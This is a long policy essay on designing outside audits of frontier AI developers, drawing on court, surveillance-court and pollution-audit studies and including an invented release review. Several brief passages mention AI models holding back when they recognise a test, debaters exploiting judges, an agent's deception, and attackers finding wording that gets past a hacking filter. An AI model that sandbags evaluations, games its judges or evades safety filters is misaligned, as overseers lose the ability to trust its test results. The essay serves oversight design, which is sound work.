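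Three proposed laws would use reviews differently. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so reviewers would have to produce findings that an official could use to approve or reject the release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so reviewers would have less to measure a developer against. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and is the most specific of the three about where reviewers would work.

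Embedded government evaluators would not depend on developers to hire them or invite them back. But the government usually pays experts less than developers do, and its evaluators would answer to officials whose priorities can change after an election. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could continue alongside federal reviews.

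Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokers. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to join FINRA and fund it through fees. FINRA writes rules, examines members with its own staff, and can fine firms or bar people from the industry. Brokers can't switch to a more agreeable examiner, as AI developers often can.

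A similar body for AI could employ full-time specialists who didn't depend on any single developer, but they would still depend on the developers as a group. If all the large developers wanted the same weak rule, the body would find it hard to resist them. FINRA is partly protected from such pressure because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, inspects it and must approve most of its rules, and because people from the industry hold only a minority of its board seats.

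An AI version without a government supervisor would lack the most important of these protections. The accord already has some of this weakness, because the companies that signed it agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, but no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve what they write.

### Technical specialists or assurance firms?

The four arrangements that already call for outside review differ most in how much they say about expertise:

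| Arrangement | Who may review | Expertise required | Independence required | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor or evaluator hired by the developer | Undefined | "Independent," undefined | Nobody outside the company |
| Illinois act | Third party hired by the developer | Ability to audit compliance | Independent of the developer | Outsiders, through published results |
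| EU scientific panel | Experts chosen by the Commission | Current scientific or technical knowledge of AI | Independent of every AI provider | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | External evaluators chosen by the developer | Knowledge of the specific risk and experience in testing models | Independent and external | The AI Office can question the choice |

Both European arrangements clearly favor technical specialists. Illinois leans toward assurance firms because its audits concern compliance, but a serious audit would still need people who can test a model. The accord favors neither. Its four layers will look familiar to an accounting firm, but its wording would also allow a small nonprofit that only tests AI. California has made no clear choice, and its working groups could still favor either kind of reviewer.

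A developer might be able to meet the requirements of both the accord and Illinois by hiring one large assurance firm. To follow the European Code as well, it would need someone who could test the model for dangers such as biological risks, either from that firm or from a specialist like SecureBio.

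## Can generalists judge technical evidence about AI?

An accounting firm that audits a developer, or a board committee that reads the auditor's report, has to judge technical evidence it could not have produced itself. Judges in US antitrust cases, which concern monopolies, mergers and price fixing, have long been in the same position. Economists testify for each side, often using statistical models, and a judge who may never have studied economics decides whom to believe.

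### What economics training did for judges

*Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) examines 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. Federal trial judges made 641 of them, and judges inside the Federal Trade Commission made the rest. Baye and Wright called a decision complex if it contained at least one of 14 terms, such as "econometrics," "regression" and "expert report," which made 222 decisions complex and 492 simple. They counted a judge as trained if the judge had already taken a short course in basic economics at George Mason University's Law and Economics Center.

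The main measure of quality was whether anyone appealed, because parties who have hired economists are well placed to notice a mistake. Parties appealed about 50 percent of complex decisions and 26 percent of simple ones. They appealed 23 percent of decisions by trained judges and 36 percent of those by untrained judges. After adjustments for the type of case, who brought it, the region and the year, complexity raised the chance of an appeal by about 11 percentage points. Training lowered it by about 11 points in simple cases, though the evidence was fairly weak, and made no detectable difference in complex ones.

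Baye and Wright concluded that some antitrust cases are too complex for generalist judges and that basic training doesn't solve the problem. The conclusion about training is less certain than it sounds, because their estimate for complex cases is compatible with anything from roughly a 15-point fall in appeals to a 32-point rise. Training could therefore have helped as much in complex cases as in simple ones. An appeal also shows only that a party thought it could win. When a lot of money is at stake, companies are more likely to hire expert witnesses and have more reason to appeal.

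The number of antitrust opinions a judge had already written made almost no difference, just as practice did little to improve patent judges' claim constructions. *What's So Special About Patent Law?* (Goodman, 2016) argues for a possible reason, which is that the technology makes patent cases difficult, but Congress tried to help by giving judges more experience with the law. By the same reasoning, someone who has read twenty developers' safety frameworks may know what they usually contain but still be unable to recognize a poor test.

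### Expertise can come with a viewpoint

Some judges become specialists while sitting on a generalist court, because they write far more opinions in one field than chance would give them. Curry and Miller examined 606 votes in 202 antitrust cases, which three federal appeals courts decided between 1995 and 2005. Liberals tend to favor stricter antitrust enforcement than conservatives do, so the researchers estimated how much a judge's politics affected the chance of a vote to find a violation:

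| Judge's background | Very liberal judge | Very conservative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Writes unusually many antitrust opinions | 49% | 17% |
| Had antitrust expertise before appointment | 37% | 26% |
| Neither | 23% | 24% |

Only five judges counted as frequent authors, but the pattern held when the researchers left out any one of them. These specialists divided along political lines even though they sat on a generalist court. As on the Federal Circuit, expertise may have strengthened the influence of judges' broader beliefs. Judges with strong views about antitrust might also ask to write the opinions.

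Training can also change a judge's views. The center that trained the judges in Baye and Wright's study had run the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges since 1976, with funding from corporations and pro-business foundations. By 1990, about 40 percent of federal judges had attended its two-week course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares judges' decisions before and after they attended. The course was often full and accepted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

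After attending the course, appeals judges were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor and environmental agencies. Trial judges were about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes; Milton Friedman, an instructor, wanted to legalize drugs. Appeals judges also used more economic language in their opinions, but their use of statistical language did not increase. The judges seem to have learned more about how to think about policy than about how to check numbers.

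The result on agencies warrants some caution because, in several versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to shift before they took the course. Some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing.

Ash and colleagues point out that the course taught only mainstream economics. Its instructors included liberals and conservatives, although one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got uncontroversial topics such as supply and demand. A course can therefore be accurate and still shift its students' views in one direction. If developers paid for a course on AI evaluation, it might teach auditors a lot about criminals misusing models and very little about the risks of developers' own internal use of them.

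The Manne study offers another explanation for the lower appeal rate that Baye and Wright found. By the late 1990s, about half of federal appeals went before a panel with at least one graduate of the course. Parties may have appealed trained judges' decisions less often because those decisions were better, or because they expected the appeals judges to reason the same way.

### How to use expertise without having it

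Judges can also rely on experts without becoming experts themselves, but those experts may disagree. In a 2002 case that Curry and Miller quote, buyers of high-fructose corn syrup accused its manufacturers of fixing prices. The buyers' economist found that prices were higher during the alleged conspiracy than before or after it. The manufacturers' economist produced a competing analysis, and the buyers hired another expert to rebut it. A judge without statistical training would have had little basis for choosing between the two sides' analyses.

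Other evidence in the case was easier to assess. The manufacturers all charged 90 percent as much for one grade of syrup as for a sweeter grade, and they explained that it was 90 percent as sweet. The appeals court replied that prices in a competitive market depend on production costs, so the explanation did not rule out price fixing. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, was an antitrust expert, but a careful reader doesn't need that expertise to follow this argument.

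Posner also urged the trial judge to appoint a neutral expert. Since a judge can't easily tell who is neutral, he suggested asking the two sides' experts to agree on someone. Judges rarely appoint experts, and none of the 714 decisions in Baye and Wright's sample involved a court-appointed one.

A technical adviser explains the evidence to the judge in private. This lets the judge ask basic questions without embarrassment, but if the parties never hear the answers, they can't correct any mistakes.

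Judges can also demand reasons they can check. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, a federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for the expert to testify. The judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether the field generally accepts it, though general acceptance is little help when the whole field is mistaken.

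All four tools work less well when every available expert makes the same assumption:

| Tool | What it requires | What happens if all the experts share a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing experts | Two well-funded sides with access to the same evidence | Neither side challenges it, so the judge takes it as settled |
| Neutral expert | A qualified person without ties, whom both sides can question | The expert endorses it with extra authority |
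| Technical adviser | A trusted expert and, ideally, a record of the advice | The adviser passes it on in private, where nobody can object |
| Checkable reasons | Access to data and methods, and enough time to examine them | The reasoning may be sound but start from the wrong place |

Requiring experts to give reasons is probably the best of the four protections, because it forces them to state their assumptions. A generalist may then ask why everyone accepts an assumption that the experts stopped questioning years ago.

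### Can debating AI systems help non-experts?

AI researchers have tried using AI systems as opposing experts. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. They often compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

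*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result. Its judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and software checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) described experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half started with a false belief about their topic.

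| Study | Judges | Accuracy without help and with debate | Accuracy without help and with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60%, then 88% | 60%, then 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 48%, then 76% | 48%, then 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63%, then 70% | 61%, then 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41%, then 58% | 51%, then 49% |

Debate helped people in all three studies, but much less in the later ones. The judges in the 2024 experiment could rely on verified quotations, but an auditor can't determine whether a model is dangerous by checking a quotation. The 58 percent in the 2026 study is only slightly better than guessing between two possible answers.

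An auditor who hears only from the developer is closer to the people in the COVID-19 study who had a single adviser. Of those who began with the right answer and then heard the adviser argue for the wrong one, only 49 percent still gave the right answer at the end. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Hearing only one side may therefore become riskier as AI systems become more persuasive.

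Several judges can do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate answers after a debate and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. This suggests that members of an audit committee should write down their own conclusions before they meet.

Results for AI judges are mixed. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They asked AI judges whether a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems were correct, with or without comments from an AI critic. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested, mostly by getting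 the judge to reject wrong answers.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference. An auditor might therefore get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique of the developer's report, as long as someone checks the objections.

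In the three studies with human judges, one debater always had the right answer, which made judging easier than in a real audit, where both systems could be wrong. The debaters were also usually copies of the same model, so, like human experts, they could share a mistaken assumption and never argue about it.

Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained through debate, describes this as likely unless the rules restrict the debaters. Word limits prevented it in the study's tests but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

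### When the auditor's tools come from the developer

AI tools already let generalists examine more than they could alone. An accountant who can't read code could ask a model what a monitoring program does, or have it compare thousands of internal records with the developer's published promises. The accountant would still need a way to notice the model's mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, a generalist might have accepted the AI summary that didn't make an agent's deception clear.

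People find it especially hard to check a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to give people useful help when they can already see such a system's answer. An auditor who has found fifty summaries accurate has little reason to look closely at the next one, even if it contains the first serious mistake.

Using the developer's own model adds other risks, even if the developer is honest. If the developer's training methods left its models unable to detect a certain kind of flaw, the auditor's tool may miss that flaw too. The developer might also be able to see the auditor's questions and work out what the auditor is looking for. And if the developer updates the model during the audit, the auditor may be unable to repeat earlier work.

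An auditor could reduce these risks by running the same analysis on models from two companies and reading the original records wherever the models disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because models from different companies may have learned from similar data. The auditor should therefore read a random sample of records by hand and hide known problems among the records to see whether the tools find them. A generalist can organize this, but may need a specialist to create realistic problems.

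### An example: the claim that a model can't hack a company

Suppose a developer says its new model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help. As evidence, it reports 40 attempts on simulated networks, all of which failed. A generalist could check:

- whether the developer tested the version it plans to release, and whether the claim would still matter if a person helped the model when it got stuck
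- whether the report leaves out any tests or attempts
- who designed the tests, who paid for them and who could edit the report
- whether the conclusion follows from the results.

Forty failed attempts do not show that a model cannot do a task. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would still fail 40 times in a row about 67 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). An attacker who let it try 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). These calculations assume that each attempt is independent, but they require no knowledge of AI. The developer can conclude only that the model rarely succeeds under the tested conditions.

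When a model fails a hacking test, it takes a specialist to judge whether the test conditions drew out its full ability (evaluators call this elicitation). The model may have refused to help, run out of time or lacked a standard hacking tool, or it may have recognized the test and held back. A specialist would read the records of the attempts to find out why they failed, then try again with the safeguards off and with better tools and instructions. They might also train the model further on hacking tasks.

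If the model then succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts with the right tools, the developer's claim would be false, even though every number in its original report was correct. A generalist could have approved the scope and found no omissions or conflicts without realizing that the testers had given the model the wrong tools.

A generalist can at least find out how hard the testers tried, for example by asking for results at several time limits. If the model got further into the network with each increase in time, and the testers stopped at four hours to save money, anyone can see on a graph that they hadn't found its limit. But if the results stopped improving after an hour, only a specialist could say whether the model had reached its limit or needed a different tool.

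## How should specialists and generalists divide the work of AI oversight?

Neither kind of reviewer can safely audit a frontier AI developer alone. A generalist may not recognize a poor test, and a specialist may have ties to the developer or share its blind spots. Courts have tried several arrangements for combining the two, but AI audits differ from court cases in ways that affect which would work.

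### How an AI audit differs from a court case

| Difference | Effect on specialization | Reason | What an audit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually no opposing party | More necessary and more dangerous | The reviewer must find the weak points unaided, and nobody objects if the reviewer is lenient | Someone whose job is to argue against the developer's case |
| No appeal | More dangerous | A specialist's mistake stands | A second body that can reopen a conclusion |
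| Little published reasoning | More dangerous | Outsiders can't tell a sound judgment from a biased one | Published reasons, even if some details stay secret |
| The reviewer gathers the facts | More necessary | Good judgment can't make up for a badly run test | Skilled testers with direct access to the model |
| Few companies under review | More dangerous | Reviewers keep meeting the same people | Many reviewers, with limits on their ties |
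| Unsettled science | More necessary and more dangerous | Only specialists know the methods' weaknesses, but they have no agreed answers to check themselves against | Competing methods, and conclusions that expire |

Governments and developers could change the first three by agreement. They have much less control over the last three, so an audit system has to work with few companies and imperfect tests.

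### Specialists find the facts and others decide

Rai (2002) argued in *Specialized Trial Courts* that patent cases are hard mainly because of their scientific facts, not their legal principles. Rai therefore wanted specialists at the trial level, where courts establish facts. The appeals court would defer to them on those facts and concentrate on the law.

The American system did almost the reverse. Generalists ran the trials, and the specialized Federal Circuit often decided factual questions again. Only four of its 11 active judges had technical training at the time, and Rai pointed out that even they could not know the dozens of fields in which people get patents.

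One of Rai's examples concerns a patent on a way of entering and storing data. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it without undue experimentation. The trial court found that this one said too little about the necessary computer program, and several expert witnesses had testified that more detail would have saved time. The Federal Circuit overturned the finding and, in Rai's view, then turned its own reading of the facts into something like a rule that software patents need to disclose very little, however complex the program. Doctrinal drift can start when a court treats a fact about one technology at one time as settled law. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it kept relying on an old finding that models of a certain size can't help with a cyberattack.

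Rai expected specialist judges to know something about scientific methods and to rely heavily on court-appointed experts, rather than to be experts in every science themselves. Ordinary judges may lack even that background. In a survey of state trial judges that Rai cites, only 5 percent clearly understood what it means for a scientific claim to be falsifiable, and 4 percent understood error rates clearly.

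Rai accepted that a specialized trial court might suffer from capture or tunnel vision, but thought these problems would do less harm there than in an appeals court, because appeals courts develop the law. Nobody has tested the full proposal. The Patent Pilot Program gave some trial judges more practice with patent cases without clearly improving their accuracy, but Congress didn't tell the Federal Circuit to defer to those judges.

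In AI, a specialist evaluator would report what a model did, and somebody else would decide whether to release it. This goes further than Rai's proposal, in which appeals judges would still have specialized in patent law. Testers would still have a lot of influence, because they choose what to test. The decision-makers should therefore say in advance which questions they need answered and what results would change their minds.

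### Mixed panels

Europe's Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023, puts technical and legal judges on the same panel. Panels in its central division normally have two legal judges and one technical judge. Appeals on technical matters usually go to three legal judges and two technical ones. Technical judges vote like any other judge, and the court chooses them from a pool to suit the case, so a chemist might help decide a dispute over a drug.

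American judges have to get technical help in other ways. Many Federal Circuit judges hire law clerks with science or engineering degrees, according to *Judging Patents*, but judges mostly learn about the technology from experts hired by the parties. A technical judge has no client and can answer colleagues' questions throughout deliberations. But if a panel has only one, the other judges may accept that judge's view, and the parties aren't in the room to correct it.

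The European court's technical judges may also have conflicts of interest. They made up 51 of the first 85 judges appointed, and many work part-time while practicing as patent attorneys. A judge could help decide how broadly to read battery patents and then return to a firm that advises battery makers. The court has conflict-of-interest rules, but disqualifying a judge from one case doesn't remove a client's interest in the precedent that case sets. The court is too new for its record to show whether these ties affect its rulings.

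AI panels would face the same problem because so many qualified people work for developers or hope to. A panel could exclude anyone currently working for a developer and include two technical specialists from different backgrounds. The generalists might then hear the two specialists disagree.

### Specialists inside a generalist body

A court can also let individual judges specialize while the court still hears every kind of case. *Specialize the Judge, Not the Court* (Damle, 2005) recommended this for American appeals courts, using Germany's Federal Constitutional Court as a model. That court has two groups of eight judges, and each judge takes the lead on particular areas of law. The lead judge, called the rapporteur, researches the case and drafts a proposed decision. The group then discusses the draft and votes, and the rapporteur's vote counts the same as any other judge's.

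Damle wanted to keep the benefits of expertise without tunnel vision, capture or excessive policymaking by judges. Each regional appeals court would still hear a wide range of cases, and none would have a monopoly on a subject. If this system had covered patents, a dozen courts could each have had their own patent experts, and those experts could have disagreed with each other.

The main risk is that busy colleagues will leave the decision to the rapporteur. Specialists can also bring a viewpoint with them, as the judges who often wrote antitrust opinions did. Having a second judge read the evidence independently would help, but it would use up some of the time that specialization saves.

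This arrangement would suit a regulator that already oversees several industries. Its AI specialist could explain how a model's safeguards work, and a colleague from aviation might ask what happens if two of them fail together. The arrangement might also suit a developer's board committee, if the committee's technical member didn't work for the company.

### An assigned critic

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court resembles an AI audit more closely than most courts do. Since 1978 it has ruled in secret on government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. Its generalist judges hear only the government's side because telling the targets would defeat the purpose of monitoring them.

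The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp. But the government often revised or withdrew weak applications before submitting a final version. In 2013 the presiding judge reported that about 24 percent of applications over three months had undergone substantial changes. Judges also approve nearly all ordinary criminal wiretap requests, where they likewise hear only from the government. A high approval rate could therefore mean either lenient judges or careful applicants. Similarly, if every audited AI model passed, the auditors could be lenient or the developers careful.

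In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had allowed the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, based on an interpretation of the law that no opposing lawyer had challenged. Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the court to choose at least five outside advisers eligible for security clearances. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate.

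The advisers have influenced some cases. In 2015 one of them argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search intercepted messages for information about Americans. The judge disagreed, but ordered the FBI to report certain searches. In 2018 the court heard from outside advisers again and ruled that some of the FBI's search procedures broke the law, partly because the FBI did not keep separate records of searches about Americans. A higher court upheld the ruling on record-keeping, and the government changed the procedures.

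Statistics don't show how much the advisers influence the court's behavior. In 2017 the court completely refused 26 of 1,614 applications and changed or partly refused another 441. These figures make the court look much tougher than the older ones did, but the court counted the two sets differently, and the advisers took part in very few cases.

A critic who sees only the government's account may also miss factual mistakes. In 2016 and 2017, four judges each approved an application to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later checked the applications against the FBI's own files, which the judges had not seen, and found 17 significant errors and omissions.

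To bring more scrutiny to individual cases, a 2024 law requires the court to designate lawyers to write an analysis of the weaknesses in applications to monitor Americans. But it also confines the outside advisers to issues the judge identifies, which makes it harder for them to raise a problem the judge has overlooked.

AI critics should have fewer restrictions. They would need the original test records, permission to request new tests and the freedom to raise their own concerns. They should take part in every high-risk review, because a reviewer who has missed a problem has no reason to call for a critic.

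### Appeal to a generalist body

Kesan and Ball, following the legal scholar Richard Revesz, distinguish specialized courts whose decisions are reviewed by generalist regional courts, such as the Tax Court, from those whose decisions are not, such as the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court was most likely to correct the Federal Circuit on procedure and remedies, which the Supreme Court also handled in other fields. A generalist appeals body for AI should likewise concentrate on whether reviewers followed their own rules, answered serious objections and treated developers alike. If the parties disputed a technical finding, the appeals body could order a second team to repeat the test.

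Both the AI developer and the assigned critic should have a right to appeal, because the right achieves little if only one side has it. Developers would appeal a review that went against them, but they would have no reason to challenge a mistaken approval. Congress created an appeals court for surveillance cases in 1978, but it didn't hear a case until 2002. Only the government could appeal, and it had hardly ever lost.

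### A lead auditor with specialist subcontractors

No existing organization has all the skills needed to audit a frontier developer, so Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists. One subcontractor might test for biological risks while another examines computer security. The lead auditor would be responsible for the scope, conclusions and final report. A large professional services firm could work with AI testing organizations this way, but the team would still need deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance.

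When specialists each audit one part of a company, they may all be right about their parts while the audit is wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a team could thoroughly test the public version of a model without learning that employees use a version with fewer safeguards. Two systems that are safe separately may also be dangerous when connected. The lead auditor has to look for these problems, which takes a broad view of the company and enough technical knowledge to ask the right questions.

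The proposal has four levels of assurance. Its cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Who audits | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | One evaluation organization or a small team, for weeks or a few months | Hidden systems, intentional concealment and abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Accredited evaluators with any specialists they need, for months | Problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
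| 3, high | Several accredited auditors, over years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Accredited auditors and many specialists working continuously, probably with government help | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit is the recommended minimum for frontier AI, and a level 2 audit is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 1, auditors accept much of what the company says. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff to check whether they follow its written policies. An experienced generalist could do many of those interviews while specialists repeat the tests.

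People who recently worked for a developer could join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not as lead auditors. This would use their knowledge without giving them control of the conclusions. It could fail if the lead auditor approved the subcontractor's work without checking it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that research suggests has improved results in financial auditing.

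They also want a broad pool of auditors, because relying on a few would discourage new methods and make any one auditor's failure more serious. Several of the report's contributors work for organizations, including METR and Apollo, that could get audit work under the proposal. These contributors have relevant experience but also an interest in giving private evaluators a large role.

### What governments should do themselves

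Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, give governments a larger role in testing. They compared nine American systems for overseeing high-risk industries, dividing each audit into designing the checks, collecting evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work when:

- the potential harm to outsiders was severe
- the risks were uncertain
- checking a company's claims was expensive
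- the auditor needed sensitive information.

In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should help run the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could examine a company's governance and security and run tests that only require asking the model questions. Governments would therefore need their own technical specialists. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people, although Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates rough.

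The study shows how governments divide the work, but it didn't measure which arrangements catch the most problems. Its recommendations are based on the idea that oversight works best when the type of auditor suits the risks. That is plausible, but a government agency can be short of staff or under political pressure. Brundage and colleagues would rely mainly on private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise or can move quickly enough. A government could follow both proposals by running the most sensitive tests itself and hiring private specialists when it lacks a particular skill.

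### Accountants and technical testers

Accountants and technical testers have already started working together on ordinary business AI. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification that combines the accountants' SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

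Under AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside audit firm collects evidence. Schellman was the first firm authorized to fill the audit role. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls, including some for risks that older certifications don't cover, such as agents taking unauthorized actions or following instructions hidden in what they read.

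Each side does roughly what it is trained for, but the arrangement has weaknesses as a model for frontier AI. AIUC launched the standard, tests against it and decides who passes, so the outside firm checks only part of the process. AIUC also has a tie to a frontier developer. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that its early investors included Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. One person's investment in a company that raised $15 million in its first round doesn't show that anyone influenced a test, but AIUC would still need to disclose it if it audited Anthropic.

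Companies whose AI agents are certified under AIUC-1 can also help shape the standard. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had one of its AI agents certified and said it would join a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape AIUC-1.

Both halves of the certification are also still changing. The AICPA asked in October for comments on proposed revisions to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Many accounting firms are only starting to consider AI work, according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*. For now, a frontier audit could adopt the division of labor more safely than the certificate.

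### A release decision, step by step

The following invented example combines these designs. Suppose a developer wants to release the model from the previous section that broke into a simulated company network in 6 of 40 attempts once testers gave it the right tools. The developer has added a filter that blocks 95 percent of hacking requests, and says the filter makes the model safe enough to sell.

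| Task | Who does it | What they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Set the questions and check for gaps | Lead auditor from an assurance firm, with a technical deputy | The scope, the level of assurance and anything the team could not examine |
| Test the model and the filter | Government specialists, with a private hacking expert | Results and general methods, but no working attacks |
| Challenge the case for release | A specialist from a different organization | The main objections, and whether anyone answered them |
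| Decide | A panel of three generalists and two technical members, none of whom ran the tests | The decision, the reasons, any dissent and members' ties to developers |
| Hear an appeal | A small generalist body | Its ruling and reasons |

Before testing starts, the panel asks how likely a determined criminal would be to succeed with the released version. The testers find that the filter works as the developer said. The filter lets 5 percent of attempts through, and the model succeeds in 15 percent of those, so each attempt has a 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent, chance of success. The developer describes the remaining risk as very small.

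The critic then reads the test records and objects that criminals can try more than once. Even if attempts were independent, 100 of them would have about a 53 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰). They might not be independent, because someone who finds wording that reliably gets past the filter can reuse it. The success rate would then return to 15 percent, and ten more attempts would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The critic asks the testers to look for such wording, and they find it in two days.

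The technical members explain how hard it would be to fix the filter and what the simulated network leaves out. The generalists ask who would suffer if the developer were wrong, and whether those people would benefit from an early release. The panel votes four to one to reject a general release but allow the developer to offer the model to 50 approved security companies for 60 days. The developer must also suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, and the specialists will test it again before any wider release. One technical member dissents, arguing that criminals can already get similar tools.

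The developer appeals because the panel approved a rival's model with a similar filter a month earlier. The appeals body asks the panel to explain the difference instead of trying to judge the filter itself. The panel replies that the rival's model had never broken into the test network. The appeals body accepts this and upholds the decision.

The panel would need legal authority to make its decision binding. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer's board would make the final decision, but it could promise to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the panel's advice. The panel's approval should expire if the developer changes the model, the filter or the tools the model can use.

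### What the combined design costs

This review would take about six weeks if testing took three and the critic, panel and appeal each took one. Delay matters to a developer whose rivals are about to release something similar, and to security companies that could use the model to protect themselves. The critic could save time by working alongside the testers, although they might start to think alike. A minor update might need only a lead auditor and a short technical test. The review should start before employees use a dangerous model widely.

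Each additional reviewer could leak an attack method or a trade secret. The developer could let only a few reviewers see the most sensitive records, on its own premises. It could then publish a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. But if the critic or the technical panel members can't see those records, they have to trust the testers on the points where mistakes could do the most harm.

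Dividing the work also makes it easier for everyone to avoid blame. The testers could say they only reported results, the panel could say it relied on the testers, and the developer could say the panel approved the release. To prevent this, the testers should sign the test results, the lead auditor should sign the statement of scope, and the panel should sign the decision. The developer should remain responsible for its product whatever the panel decides. If the model later helped someone break into a hospital's network, investigators could find out whether the testers had missed the danger, the panel had accepted it, or the developer had ignored the panel's conditions.

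## Who should choose, pay and rotate AI auditors?

Even a highly skilled auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company under review chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. AI developers usually have at least some of this control over their evaluators. Nobody has tested what would happen to AI audits if developers lost that control, but economists have run a similar experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

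### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe strict formal rules for these audits. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as environmental engineering and chemistry, and the state regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

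Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped measurements and made up the results.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group stayed under the old system for two years. For the other, they made four changes:

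- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

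Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Plants in the reformed group then polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

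Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors. In this setting at least, the old system didn't lack expertise.

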